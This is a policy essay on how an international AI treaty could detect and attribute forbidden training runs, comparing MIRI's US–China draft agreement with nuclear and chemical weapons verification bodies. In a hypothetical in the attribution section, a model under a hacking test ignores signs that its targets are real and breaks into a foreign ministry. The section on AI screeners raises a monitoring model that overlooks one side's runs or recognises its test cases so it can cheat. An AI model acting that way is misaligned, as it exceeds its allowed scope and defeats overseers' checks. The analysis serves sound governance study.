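The last row of the table depends heavily on the further test being independent of the first. A lawful batch job that looks like training on the power meter may well look like training to a network tap too, in which case the tap adds little. Partly re-running the job or checking the operator's own logs would be better, because these tests fail for different reasons. This suggests a rough order of work, in which people use cheap meters to decide where to look and then ask the operator for evidence that is harder to provide.

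### Sharing an answer without the data

A government would be more willing to allow these checks if nothing but the result left the building. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the verifier and the operator both secure. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust the result. The operator controls the room and everything that leaves it, so the verifier can leave with a pass or fail result but not a copy of the model.

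The operator's own chips could also do the check. Some AI chips already offer Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to the other party. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. It is probably not yet strong enough to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Fixing a weakness in the hardware may require replacing the chip.

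There is a case for putting the meters and taps in separate boxes. The parties could design these boxes together and publish the design, which would be simple and the same for every state. Engineers from each side would take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts. The rival powers would have to cooperate quite closely on the engineering, which could be a good early project even before they agree on a treaty.

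In theory, cryptography offers the strongest guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training on the same hardware would take more than 80 years.

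A proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks takes less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of the training. But it doesn't show how the operator trained the model. A proof of any kind covers only the job the operator chose to prove, so it can't rule out another job running on nearby chips.

None of these methods allows the kind of outside check that Koch made on the test ban's recordings. If a sealed computer gives a wrong "pass", nobody outside the room can repeat the calculation. Before the program is used, members could still inspect it, agree on it and test it on cases with known answers. These checks would cover only the method, so members would have to accept that some errors in particular cases will stay hidden. That seems acceptable for protecting a company's most valuable secrets, provided that a "fail" leads to an inspection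 and not straight to a penalty.

### When the screener is itself an AI model

A secretariat with hundreds of alerts to review would want AI models to help sort them, and the models might be able to do more. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that an AI system trusted by all sides could examine a secret model and reveal only its conclusion, though they add that this depends on favourable developments in the technology.

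Trust would be a problem from the start, because the strongest AI systems come from American and Chinese companies. Chinese officials would ask whether an American model had learned to overlook American training runs. Access to the model's billions of parameters would not answer that question. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese model.

A filter can also go wrong without sabotage. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on his own recordings. One version labelled every recording of a lawful task, reading users' prompts, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but missed one hidden training run completely. A user could not have told from either version which result to expect. Both came from the same researchers, who had no reason to favour anyone, but a treaty body choosing between them would have decided whether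 some operators faced constant suspicion.

The members could reduce the problem by having each camp bring its own model. Both models would analyse the same sealed recordings, and human analysts would review the cases where they disagreed. The body could also mix in recordings of known training and known lawful work from several countries, and publish how each model did. These tests would catch honest errors better than deliberate ones, since a model built to cheat might recognise the test cases. It would therefore be safer to keep a simple published rule as the first filter, like the test ban's magnitude threshold, and have AI models advise the analysts on the alerts it produces.

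### Who is to blame

Even if analysts can establish that a forbidden training run took place in a rented data centre, they may not know who was responsible. The developer who wrote the code is the obvious suspect, but the cloud provider or the host government may have knowingly helped or been careless.

Cloud providers have the best records. Ansari notes that they already log each customer's chip types, hours of use and network traffic, mostly for billing. However, a customer can split a job among several providers.

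Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report to settle who is to blame for a violation. A provider or host government is closer to the chips than any international body, so it should notice a violation first. If it reports the customer, suspicion falls on the customer, but if it stays silent, it becomes a suspect too. The idea is attractive because it gives everyone in the chain a reason to report violations and needs no new technology.

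The reporting rule conflicts with the privacy tools described above, however. Confidential Computing usually serves to hide a customer's work from the cloud provider, so a provider that reports nothing may not have known what the customer was doing. A treaty could require providers to report only what they can still measure, such as the number of chips and hours used. A government could also abuse the rule by secretly ordering a run and then reporting the company that carried it out.

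An AI model may also act against its instructions, which makes it even harder to assign blame. Suppose a laboratory tests how well a model can hack. The testers tell it to attack only simulated targets, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. Despite signs that its surroundings are real, the model breaks into the computers of a ministry in a rival country.

The ministry's security staff might trace the break-in to the company and could reasonably mistake it for an attack by the company's government. Power readings would not help, because a model probably uses its chips in much the same way when it breaks into a server as when it answers a question. The instructions the testers gave the model would clear the government, but the laboratory holds them.

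Even within the company, more than one person could be to blame. Someone misconfigured the test, and someone else trained a model that carried on when it had reason to stop. No treaty can punish the model, so the simplest rule would be to hold operators responsible for whatever their models do, as states are responsible for the nuclear material on their territory. The penalty would then depend partly on intention. It would also make sense to reduce the penalty for operators that report incidents promptly, because outsiders may otherwise never learn of them.

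A government could blame a deliberate intrusion on a model acting outside its instructions. To guard against that, a treaty could require laboratories to deposit a sealed copy of the instructions for every high-risk test before it begins, so that nobody can write them afterwards.

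## A draft AI treaty that gives two states all the data

The fullest text on who should interpret evidence about AI is the fifteen-article draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if built with today's methods. To prevent that, the agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and puts almost all AI chips under inspection. Few governments would accept a cap that low today, but the clauses on evidence would work in much the same way with a higher one.

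### A council of two

The draft's governing body is an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only when both members agree. It sets the budget, approves inspections and appoints the Director-General, who heads a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. Under Article III, either member alone can also veto the technical body's decisions.

The other members of the agreement have no vote. They can attend a review conference every three years, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions. Amendments bind everyone as soon as the council's members agree on them.

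The technical body does much of what the IAEA's secretariat does. It keeps a register of chips, chooses the monitoring methods at data centres and collects tips from governments and whistleblowers. The IAEA's staff keep what they learn to themselves, but Article X makes the technical body pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China. Under the article, the body "does not filter or withhold" anything from them. The two governments then combine this information with their own intelligence and reach separate conclusions. Only they get the kind of access that every member of the test ban treaty has to its seismic recordings.

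### Stopping work without accusing anyone

Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must first report it, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then each approve it in writing. Either can refuse, and the article doesn't require a reason. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

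Article VII applies a similar rule to hardware. If the technical body thinks its methods can't give enough assurance about what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody claims it broke the agreement. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. The IAEA has no comparable power. When its inspectors lose track of material, it reports this, but the plant can keep running.

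This may be the draft's most useful idea, because a monitoring body will often be unable to identify what it has detected. The test ban's secretariat could only say that it didn't know what caused the two small events near Lop Nur. Under Article VII, saying the same about a data centre would have a practical result.

Shutting down a site after every alert would also repeatedly cut off lawful services, because most alerts about AI chips would probably be false. The article refers to the limits of "current verification methods", so it may be meant for sites that nobody can monitor properly, not for single odd readings. It doesn't define how much assurance is enough, so whoever sets that level will decide how many lawful data centres are shut down.

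The draft also settles some questions of intent and blame by rule. Article II treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Each government must prevent forbidden runs anywhere in its jurisdiction, so a run on rented chips counts against the host country even if the customer is foreign. This is hard on a host that a customer has deceived, but it avoids months of argument over who was responsible for the run.

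### An alert in a small country

Suppose a small member hosts a declared site with 1,000 H100 chips, and the power meters begin to show the regular pattern of a training run. The technical body receives the readings and passes them to Washington and Beijing. Under Article XI, either power can raise a formal concern. The host must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.) If the explanation doesn't satisfy the council, the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

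The whole process takes about six days, plus the time the two powers need to agree. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes need to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations:

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach the limit | What the host has had to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Nothing |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Nothing |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Acknowledge, explain and probably admit inspectors |

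At 10,000 chips, the run could finish before the host had to confirm that it had received the question. The deadlines are therefore better suited to investigating a run than to stopping one. Of the peaceful measures, only the switch-off clause and any inspectors already on site could be fast enough.

A larger run would give inspectors more time. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of 2025. A run of that size would keep 10,000 chips busy for roughly 12 days, so inspectors could arrive about halfway through. This partly justifies the low cap, since a cheat who exceeds it is still some way from the most powerful models.

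The host can object to particular inspectors, because both it and the state that asked for the visit must approve the team, but it has no vote on whether it broke the agreement. If the two powers decide that it did, they can make it give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. If the host is a close ally of one of them, that power can stop the case alone, as Russia stopped the investigators in Syria at the Security Council.

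### An alert in the United States

Suppose that Chinese satellites photograph new cooling equipment at an American aluminium smelter. Smelters use about as much electricity as large data centres, and the MIRI team suggests inspecting all of them in case a government has secretly converted one. China raises its concern. The United States acknowledges it within 36 hours and replies on the fifth day that the plant makes aluminium. China then asks for a challenge inspection.

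Article X requires the council's consensus for the inspection. The council has two members, and one of them, the United States, is the suspected state. No clause makes a member stand aside when the case concerns its own territory, so on the plain wording the United States can block the inspection by declining to agree.

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those in the chemical weapons convention, but its rule for approving them is different. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. If the MIRI draft copied this rule, either power's request to inspect the other would go ahead automatically, because there would be no third member to stop it. Washington and Beijing might find that alarming, but the draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year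 in each country, which would limit harassment.

China would treat a refusal as close to a confession, and could withhold its approval for every monitored training run in the United States until inspectors had seen the smelter. That pressure might be enough when the secret is small, but it seems much weaker against a government that believes it is months away from a decisive technology.

The switch-off clause does not help with undeclared sites. It would work better at a declared American data centre, but the United States may be able to block it there because it can veto the technical body's decisions. Article VII refers to what the technical body "assesses", and the draft does not make clear whether an assessment counts as a decision. If it does, each power can keep its own chips running, a gap the drafters could close with one sentence.

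China could still use Article XII, which lets any member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence take what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes, normally as a last resort. China would judge its own evidence. The council reviews such actions afterwards but can condemn one only by consensus, so China could block a condemnation just as the United States blocked the inspection.

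The draft gives its two main members the same data but no way to settle a dispute over what the data mean. Sharing meter readings would still leave the two governments less room for misunderstanding than relying on rumours and satellite pictures. But Washington and Beijing already disagree about the recordings from Lop Nur, which both can download.

### Why MIRI gave up on a central agency

MIRI had first tried a more conventional design. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published in August 2025 by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, sets out that design in detail.

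| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A conference of all members and a council of 15 | A council of the United States and China |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Both powers |
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as a yes | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing |
| Who sees data on declared runs | The agency alone, until it finds a violation | The technical body and both powers |
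| Who interviews AI researchers | The agency | The United States and China |
| Who pays | All members | The council's members |

Under the earlier draft, eight of 15 votes would have been enough to send inspectors to the smelter. That draft also had a sensible compromise on secrecy. The agency would have kept training data confidential, but if it found a violation, it would have had to give every member enough information to check the finding.

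The main argument for the new version is that the two powers would accept it much more readily. Scher and colleagues think both governments would insist on verification based on their own analysis, since neither would be likely to stop its most valuable research on a foreign official's assurance that the other had stopped. The drafters also want the powers to give up as little autonomy as possible, and point out that an international body with a full intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented. Because the council has so few members, it can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes.

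MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers the objection that rivals would never cooperate this closely by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western Allies against Hitler. The comparison explains why the two states might sign. It is less convincing about sharing data, because the United States and Britain hid their atomic bomb project from their Soviet ally, which learned about it from spies. The alliances MIRI lists were also short, while MIRI thinks the halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades. The longest, between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan, lasted ten years, and the two sides then resumed their civil war.

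The team has not changed the design since. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers, and suggests it could be a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could be fairly neutral in a dispute between other states, such as Peru and Chile, but not in one between its own members. The posts MIRI listed on its governance blog up to September 2026 include studies of verification tools, such as limits on the connections between chips, but no revised draft.

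### What the other members give up

The limits affect projects much smaller than those of the leading laboratories. Sixteen H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, would reach 10²² operations in roughly a week. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model on them for ten days, it would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. The earlier draft would have let the university's government appeal against a long delay, whereas the current one would let it raise a concern with the council, whose two members, the United States and China, sent the inspectors.

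Other governments also have no right to the monitoring data. A member that suspects its neighbour can ask for an inspection, and the council must then provide "appropriate information", which the council selects. If the two powers clear the neighbour, nobody else can check their reasoning unless they choose to explain it.

Staying out would have serious drawbacks too. The draft lets only members own large clusters of AI chips, and MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter projects elsewhere. Before leaving, a member must give a year's notice and remove or disable all its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

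In return, small members get a check that no single great power could provide, because the United States and China rarely have a reason to support each other's lies. If both conclude from the same data that a third country carried out a forbidden training run, that is fairly strong evidence, perhaps stronger than a finding by a secretariat that depends on one of them for money. Their agreement is weaker evidence when both would gain from a guilty verdict, as they would if it shut down a promising French or Indian laboratory.

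Adding members to the council would reduce that danger, and the draft allows it. But every new member would have a veto, so on a council of five, any of the five governments could protect its friends from inspection. A larger council would not be much of an improvement unless the drafters gave up consensus, at least for inspections.

### Secrets, and the UN inspectors in Iraq

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. To reduce that risk, their draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site and requires the technical body to log access to training data and guard commercial and state secrets. The agreement would also make some secrets less valuable, since it bans research into better ways of training general AI models.

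Read literally, though, the duty to pass on everything undoes some of these protections. If a Chinese engineer tells the technical body about a hidden data centre, one paragraph of Article X requires the body to protect her identity, while another forbids it to withhold any information from China. Under Article XIII, members will not get access to models they did not train, but the technical body can request copies of those models under Article IV and must hand over whatever it receives. The drafters surely did not intend either result, and the text needs to state which clause takes precedence.

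The chip register is a more serious problem because it would show both powers the location of every large cluster in the world. The draft's notes on Article V present this as an advantage, since consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Iranian commentators have worried that inspection data could help an enemy choose targets. Under this draft, a host would know from the start that its inspection data go to two governments that might one day attack the site.

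The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show how much harm this kind of suspicion can do. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. It relied on governments for equipment and intelligence, and often borrowed its inspectors from them. To learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio communications. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any government.

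Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and now it had evidence. By then UNSCOM had left the country, just before American and British bombing in December 1998, and it never went back. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a new commission, whose staff worked for the UN and not for their own governments. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, so for almost four years nobody could check on the ground whether Iraq was rebuilding its weapons, which made it easier to claim that it was.

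The MIRI draft cites UNSCOM only as an example of enforcement, noting that Iraq's failure to comply led to the bombing. It doesn't mention the spying. The draft is better than the arrangement in Iraq in one respect, because members would openly agree to share the data with two governments, so there would be less to expose. But it also goes back to inspectors who represent governments, which the UN tried to get away from. An inspector who approves a training run on behalf of Washington or Beijing could hardly refuse to tell that government what else was in the building.

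Those problems are easier to manage between the two powers. Each would have inspectors in the other's data centres and could retaliate if the other abused its access. Brazil would have no inspectors in the United States, just as Iraq had none, so it could not retaliate in the same way.

### Other proposals

Several other plans for an AI treaty also rely on the two powers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its proposal Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as a plan for the United States to agree to regulate frontier AI jointly with China, so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which both depend on an international secretariat. It was written just after the UN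 Secretary-General backed the idea of an agency like the IAEA.

The most direct plan would put inspectors from the two rivals, the United States and China, inside the leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages and work logs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls this "Whole-Lab Inspection". The argument for it is that governments could begin at once, without waiting years for tamper-proof meters.

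The draft treaty would also produce much better evidence for attribution than a power meter can. An inspector who reads the messages may even learn whether managers knew that a training run broke the rules. But the treaty covers only companies that governments know about, so it would miss a secret military project. It would also expose almost everything a company does to the government of its main foreign competitor.

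*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, puts the trade-off between transparency and security first among the challenges of verifying an AI agreement. MIRI and the supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection both accept a large loss of secrecy between the two powers to get assurance quickly, which is justifiable if they are right about how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks AI is less dangerous would probably prefer to wait for sealed computers that report only a pass or a fail, even if making them secure takes several more years.

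## Four ways to divide the work, compared on one AI alert

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had no international secretariat. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), each country inspected the other's weapons, watched them by satellite and took disputes to a joint commission that acted only by consensus. The table compares this arrangement with the three international bodies.

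| | Test ban | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical attacks in Syria | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | Secretariat's software, then its analysts | Secretariat | Secretariat's fact-finding mission | Each government |
| Who holds the raw data | Any signatory that wants it | Secretariat | Secretariat | Each government, plus what the two exchange |
| Who identifies | Governments | Secretariat | Fact-finding mission | Each government |
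| Who attributes | Governments | Seldom in dispute, since a state answers for material on its territory | A separate investigation team | Seldom in dispute with two parties |
| Who decides on consequences | A council and the members, once the treaty is in force | Board of Governors, then the Security Council | Executive Council and Conference | The two governments |
| How it has failed | Two governments read the Lop Nur signal in opposite ways and nobody could rule between them | Iran's unexplained uranium took about six years to reach a vote, and inspectors then lost most of their access | After a Russian veto in 2017, nobody could name attackers until members voted a new mandate; inspectors' objections came out as leaks | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |

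New START worked only as well as the relationship between its two members. A commission like New START's had settled the disputes under an earlier treaty, START I. But when the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, the New START commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to counting warheads.

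Having no verification body was worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union's secret programme lasted until defectors exposed it.

### The designs

These precedents suggest four designs for an AI treaty. In the shared-data design, every member receives the meter readings and the list of alerts, and each government decides what they mean. The test ban works this way. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues for something similar, an independent network outside the UN and its vetoes, in which small organisations and governments without leading laboratories pool their analysis of public information.

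In the secretariat design, the staff keep the readings, judge them and report to a council of governments, as IAEA staff do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's proposal for a UN-convened agency of this general type. Under that proposal, the United States and China would start negotiations immediately so that a first version could exist by 2028.

In the investigation-team design, the secretariat judges whether a forbidden training run took place, and a separate team names those responsible if member states ask it to. This design follows the OPCW's work in Syria.

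MIRI's draft agreement uses the two-power design, in which all the data go to the United States and China. The two countries assess the data separately but act together.

### A warehouse with too much electricity

Much less is settled about what happens after an alert than about how to raise one. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. They leave the response open and don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

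Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations and requires owners to declare every cluster of more than 1,000 chips. The host country is mid-sized, with a competent electricity regulator and no AI laboratory. Large data centres often have their own electrical substations, and the treaty puts meters on these. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, after a day of readings, the screening program flags a substation that serves a cold-storage warehouse. The building is drawing over 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips, and its power use rises and falls in a regular pattern, as it would during a training run.

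At that size, a run would reach the cap in about 281 hours. This one has been going for 24 hours, so about 257 remain, and it would reach the cap early on Friday of the following week.

The chips belong to a local firm, which rents them through a reseller to a Chinese AI company. If the customer were American, Washington and Beijing would swap roles and little else would change. On Monday no official knows any of this. The chip maker knows who bought the chips, the reseller knows the customer, and only the customer knows the code.

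Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separate three checks that apply here: whether chips are still where they are supposed to be, whether the company using them is legitimate, and whether it is using them for something forbidden. They consider whether a US government agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Someone could do the location check by walking into the warehouse and counting the chips. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips breaks the treaty whatever it is computing, so that violation is easy to prove even if proving a forbidden use takes months.

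The comparison optimistically assumes that all four designs have the same meters. *Verification for International AI Governance* classes rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but possibly verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### The same alert under each design

Under the shared-data design, the readings reach every member on Monday morning. If the body follows the test ban's timetable, the last automatic list is out by two that afternoon and the analysts' version by Wednesday. American analysts interpret the readings as a training run. Chinese analysts correctly say that a large batch of stored questions could produce the same beat. The host's regulator can confirm that cold storage doesn't need 10 megawatts, but it has nobody who can tell which analysis is right.

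The customer soon finds out too, because any of a hundred governments could warn it. This matters far more for AI than for nuclear tests. Publishing a seismic recording can't help anyone undo an explosion, but a company that hears of an alert can stop the run, delete its logs and move the half-trained model to chips in another country.

If a government questions the host on Wednesday, the answer is due on Friday. The council then has four days to vote on an inspection. With a day for travel, inspectors arrive the following Wednesday, about 40 hours before the run reaches the cap. A government that skipped the question would save two days. The accused have the best chance to defend themselves under this design, since the host or the customer can repeat the analysis and publish any mistake they find, as Koch did with the North Korean recordings. Council members friendly to the host can also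 prevent an inspection by abstaining.

Under the secretariat design, only the staff see Monday's readings. They check the chip register, find no declared site and send the host a confidential question on Tuesday. If the host is honest, its regulator can enter the building that afternoon, and a lawful explanation would end the matter before any other government heard of it. A host that is involved, or afraid of offending Beijing, can question the meter's calibration and offer a visit next month. The staff must then decide when to stop waiting, as the IAEA's staff had to with Iran. A more intrusive protocol would help, but Rost points out that the most worrying states can decline the IAEA's because it is voluntary.

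A staff error would be hard to catch, because nobody outside the secretariat has the readings. The host can answer the charge in private before anyone makes it in public. But if the secretariat acted on a tip from an intelligence service, the host might never see the tip.

The investigation-team design works the same way until inspectors have established what happened. The secretariat then reports only that a forbidden run took place in the warehouse. A member has to ask for the separate team, and opponents can fight over its mandate and budget, as they did at the OPCW. The OPCW team's first report came three years after the attacks it covered.

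A team formed after that kind of delay can't stop a run, but the delay does less harm when the question is who should be held responsible for one. With leases, payments and login records, the team could distinguish the company that wrote the code from the reseller that asked no questions and the landlord who described the site as a cold store. Somebody must secure those records in the first hours so that they survive until the team exists. The accused get a reasoned public report that states its standard of proof. They can dispute it publicly but can't appeal.

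Under the two-power design, Washington and Beijing receive the readings at the same time on Monday, and the United States raises a concern at once. Under Scher and colleagues' deadlines, the host's explanation is due on Saturday, and if the council orders an inspection immediately, inspectors enter on Sunday. In the 24 hours between the order and their entry, officials from another member may watch the site and search any vehicle that leaves.

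But the order needs China's agreement, and the customer is Chinese. Beijing may well agree, because a company that hid such a run from its own government is a problem for China too. If the government is behind the run, it can ask for further analysis until the second Friday. The host has no vote, sees only what the council selects, and could become the target of what the draft calls protective actions if Washington finds the evidence credible.

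| Design | Who could warn the customer on Monday | Host's answer due | Earliest outside inspection | Share of the cap used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Any member government | Friday | Second Wednesday | 85% |
| Secretariat | A member of staff | No fixed date | Depends on the host | Unknown |
| Investigation team | A member of staff | No fixed date | As above; attribution months or years later | Unknown |
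| Two powers | Beijing or Washington | Saturday | Sunday | 60% |

### How the designs differ

The host's own police could be inside the warehouse within an hour under any of these designs. Most of the delay comes from other governments' doubts about whether the host will act. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that instruments that detect a violation a few hours sooner add little if questions and political deliberation take days. Under MIRI's draft, a member that discovers a run above the limit, by whatever means, must report and halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. This rule gives a host that wants to stay out of trouble a clear way to do so.

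The shared-data design is the worst at protecting secrets. It would share data on the warehouse, but the larger problem is that it would also send every lawful operator's power records to every member government, every day, for as long as the treaty lasted. The two-power design would send the same records to the two governments whose companies could profit most from them.

Unequal expertise hurts the host most when governments judge the signals. An open network like the one *Signals in the Noise* describes might help, because a university in a small state could contribute. But such a network relies mostly on public signals, and the rhythmic signal from a training run is not public. The secretariat design serves the host better, because the host receives a competent judgement it could never have produced itself.

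Each design is also open to pressure at a different point. In the secretariat design, states could apply pressure through the Director-General and the budget. Under MIRI's draft, the two powers appoint and can recall the Director-General, so the technical body would find it hard to contradict them both. The shared-data secretariat would be hard to pressure, but many governments would repeat their ally's reading. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear record that AI governance needs some mechanism to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. Only the two-power design would let China block the inspection by itself.

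What Washington and Beijing would accept is harder to judge. Chinese institutions tend to talk about the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, proposes a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls. This suggests support for a secretariat, but admitting foreign inspectors to a laboratory in Beijing would be a much bigger step. The United States once rejected a way of verifying the biological weapons ban because it feared exposing commercial secrets.

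*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, says that finding practical arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two governments' talks are vulnerable to worries over intent, access and verification.

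The two powers would probably accept the two-power design most readily. They might accept a secretariat that judged everybody else, which is roughly what they have in the nuclear field. Two governments could also start exchanging data as soon as they agreed to, whereas institutions like the nuclear ones may take "years or decades" to build, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

No design does well on everything, so there is a case for dividing the work by task. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several authors favour hybrids of the IAEA and other bodies. The arrangements below are inferences from the institutional record, except for the parts that a named source has already proposed.

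### Screening: a published rule and a log of dismissed alerts

The secretariat should publish its screening rule and keep a log of every alert that its analysts dismiss. Each entry would give a site code, the date and the reason. Under the test ban, a government can compare the automatic list with the reviewed bulletin and see what the analysts deleted. An AI body that kept its readings confidential would need the log to allow a similar check.

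Under the invented figures used earlier, the log would gain about two entries a day, so one competent person in a foreign ministry could read them all. If the warehouse had set off an alert in March and an analyst had attributed it to refrigeration, the log would show that, and any member could ask for a second look.

A serious objection to publishing the rule is that it teaches people how to evade it. A state with good engineers would test its disguises against the published program before using them. But the most effective disguise in the simulations described earlier nearly doubled the computing a run takes. The secretariat can also publish the rule and still keep its random checks secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists a combination of open infrastructure and secret test content among its best practices. A hidden rule would also leak eventually, and the states with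 the best spies would get it first.

### Data: access in tiers

Every member would receive the alerts, the log and the result of each check. Accredited analysts nominated by governments with and without AI laboratories could study the meter readings at the secretariat but not copy them. Code, training data and models would stay with the operator, where a sealed computer would test them.

Baker and colleagues have worked out how the last tier could open gradually. A test normally gives only a pass or a fail. If the evidence is ambiguous, the two sides can agree to release somewhat more information, and then to let more people examine the operator's records, beginning with its own employees. An article on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, argues that computing on private data without revealing it would let the United States and China check each other while keeping their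 secrets. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* makes a similar case for tamper-evident records that the developer doesn't hold alone.

The secretariat could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's readings, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Outsiders couldn't read the data, but they could later check whether an investigator's file was the original. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) suggests a comparable split for tracking reflective particles that countries might one day release to cool the planet. Anyone with sampling equipment could read a batch tag in the particles, while only the coordinating authority and accredited laboratories would know a hidden factory signature that exposed forgeries.

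The analysts are the weak point, because they would go home and some would report to an intelligence service, as Iraq found with UNSCOM. A ban on copies can't stop them remembering what they saw. But they could remember only when a company trained a model and roughly at what scale, which is much less than would be shared every day under the MIRI draft. Members outside the reading room would still have to trust those inside it. That is a real loss compared with the test ban, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, since even Belgium examined only a small fraction of the radionuclide data open to it.

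### Judgement: stated confidence and recorded dissent

A good report on the warehouse would give a confidence level for each claim. It might rate the presence of undeclared chips as almost certain, because inspectors counted them, and a training run as likely. It might add that there is no evidence yet on whether the host's government knew. An annex would include a note from the one analyst who still thought the chips were being used to answer stored questions, with the team's reply.

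If the body published its analyst's doubts, China's spokesman would quote them and ignore the other forty pages, just as Iran quoted the sentence that suited it in May 2025. No drafting could prevent that, and critics would say it gives every accused state a defence. But the record suggests that hiding doubt does more harm. The test ban secretariat's flat statement on Lop Nur was easy for China to use, and its later admission of uncertainty was of little use to either side. The OPCW left its toxicologists' doubts out of the Douma report, and they came out anyway, along with the accusation that it had suppressed them.

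A new body would find numerical probabilities harder to justify than words such as "likely", because it would have few confirmed violations to check its estimates against. A claim of 85 per cent would be partly guesswork. The body could at least publish how often its past alerts were right. In the invented figures, only about one alert in 21 is real after the analysts' review, and a body that had to publish that rate would find it hard to treat an alert as an accusation.

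### Response: measures that don't wait for attribution

Within hours of a credible alert, the host should have to secure the site's logs and saved models and block large data transfers out of the building, even if nobody yet knows who rented the chips. Searching vehicles, as MIRI's draft allows, is a good start, but someone could still send out a partly trained model over the network.

The next step would be to stop the suspected work for a short period, say 72 hours, if an independent test confirmed the meter reading or if the site was undeclared. The order would lapse unless the council extended it. Similarly, MIRI's draft lets its Director-General tighten certain limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council must approve them. Baker and colleagues would keep precautionary pauses for extreme cases, after requests for clarification and closer investigation, and want several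 parties to approve any enforcement.

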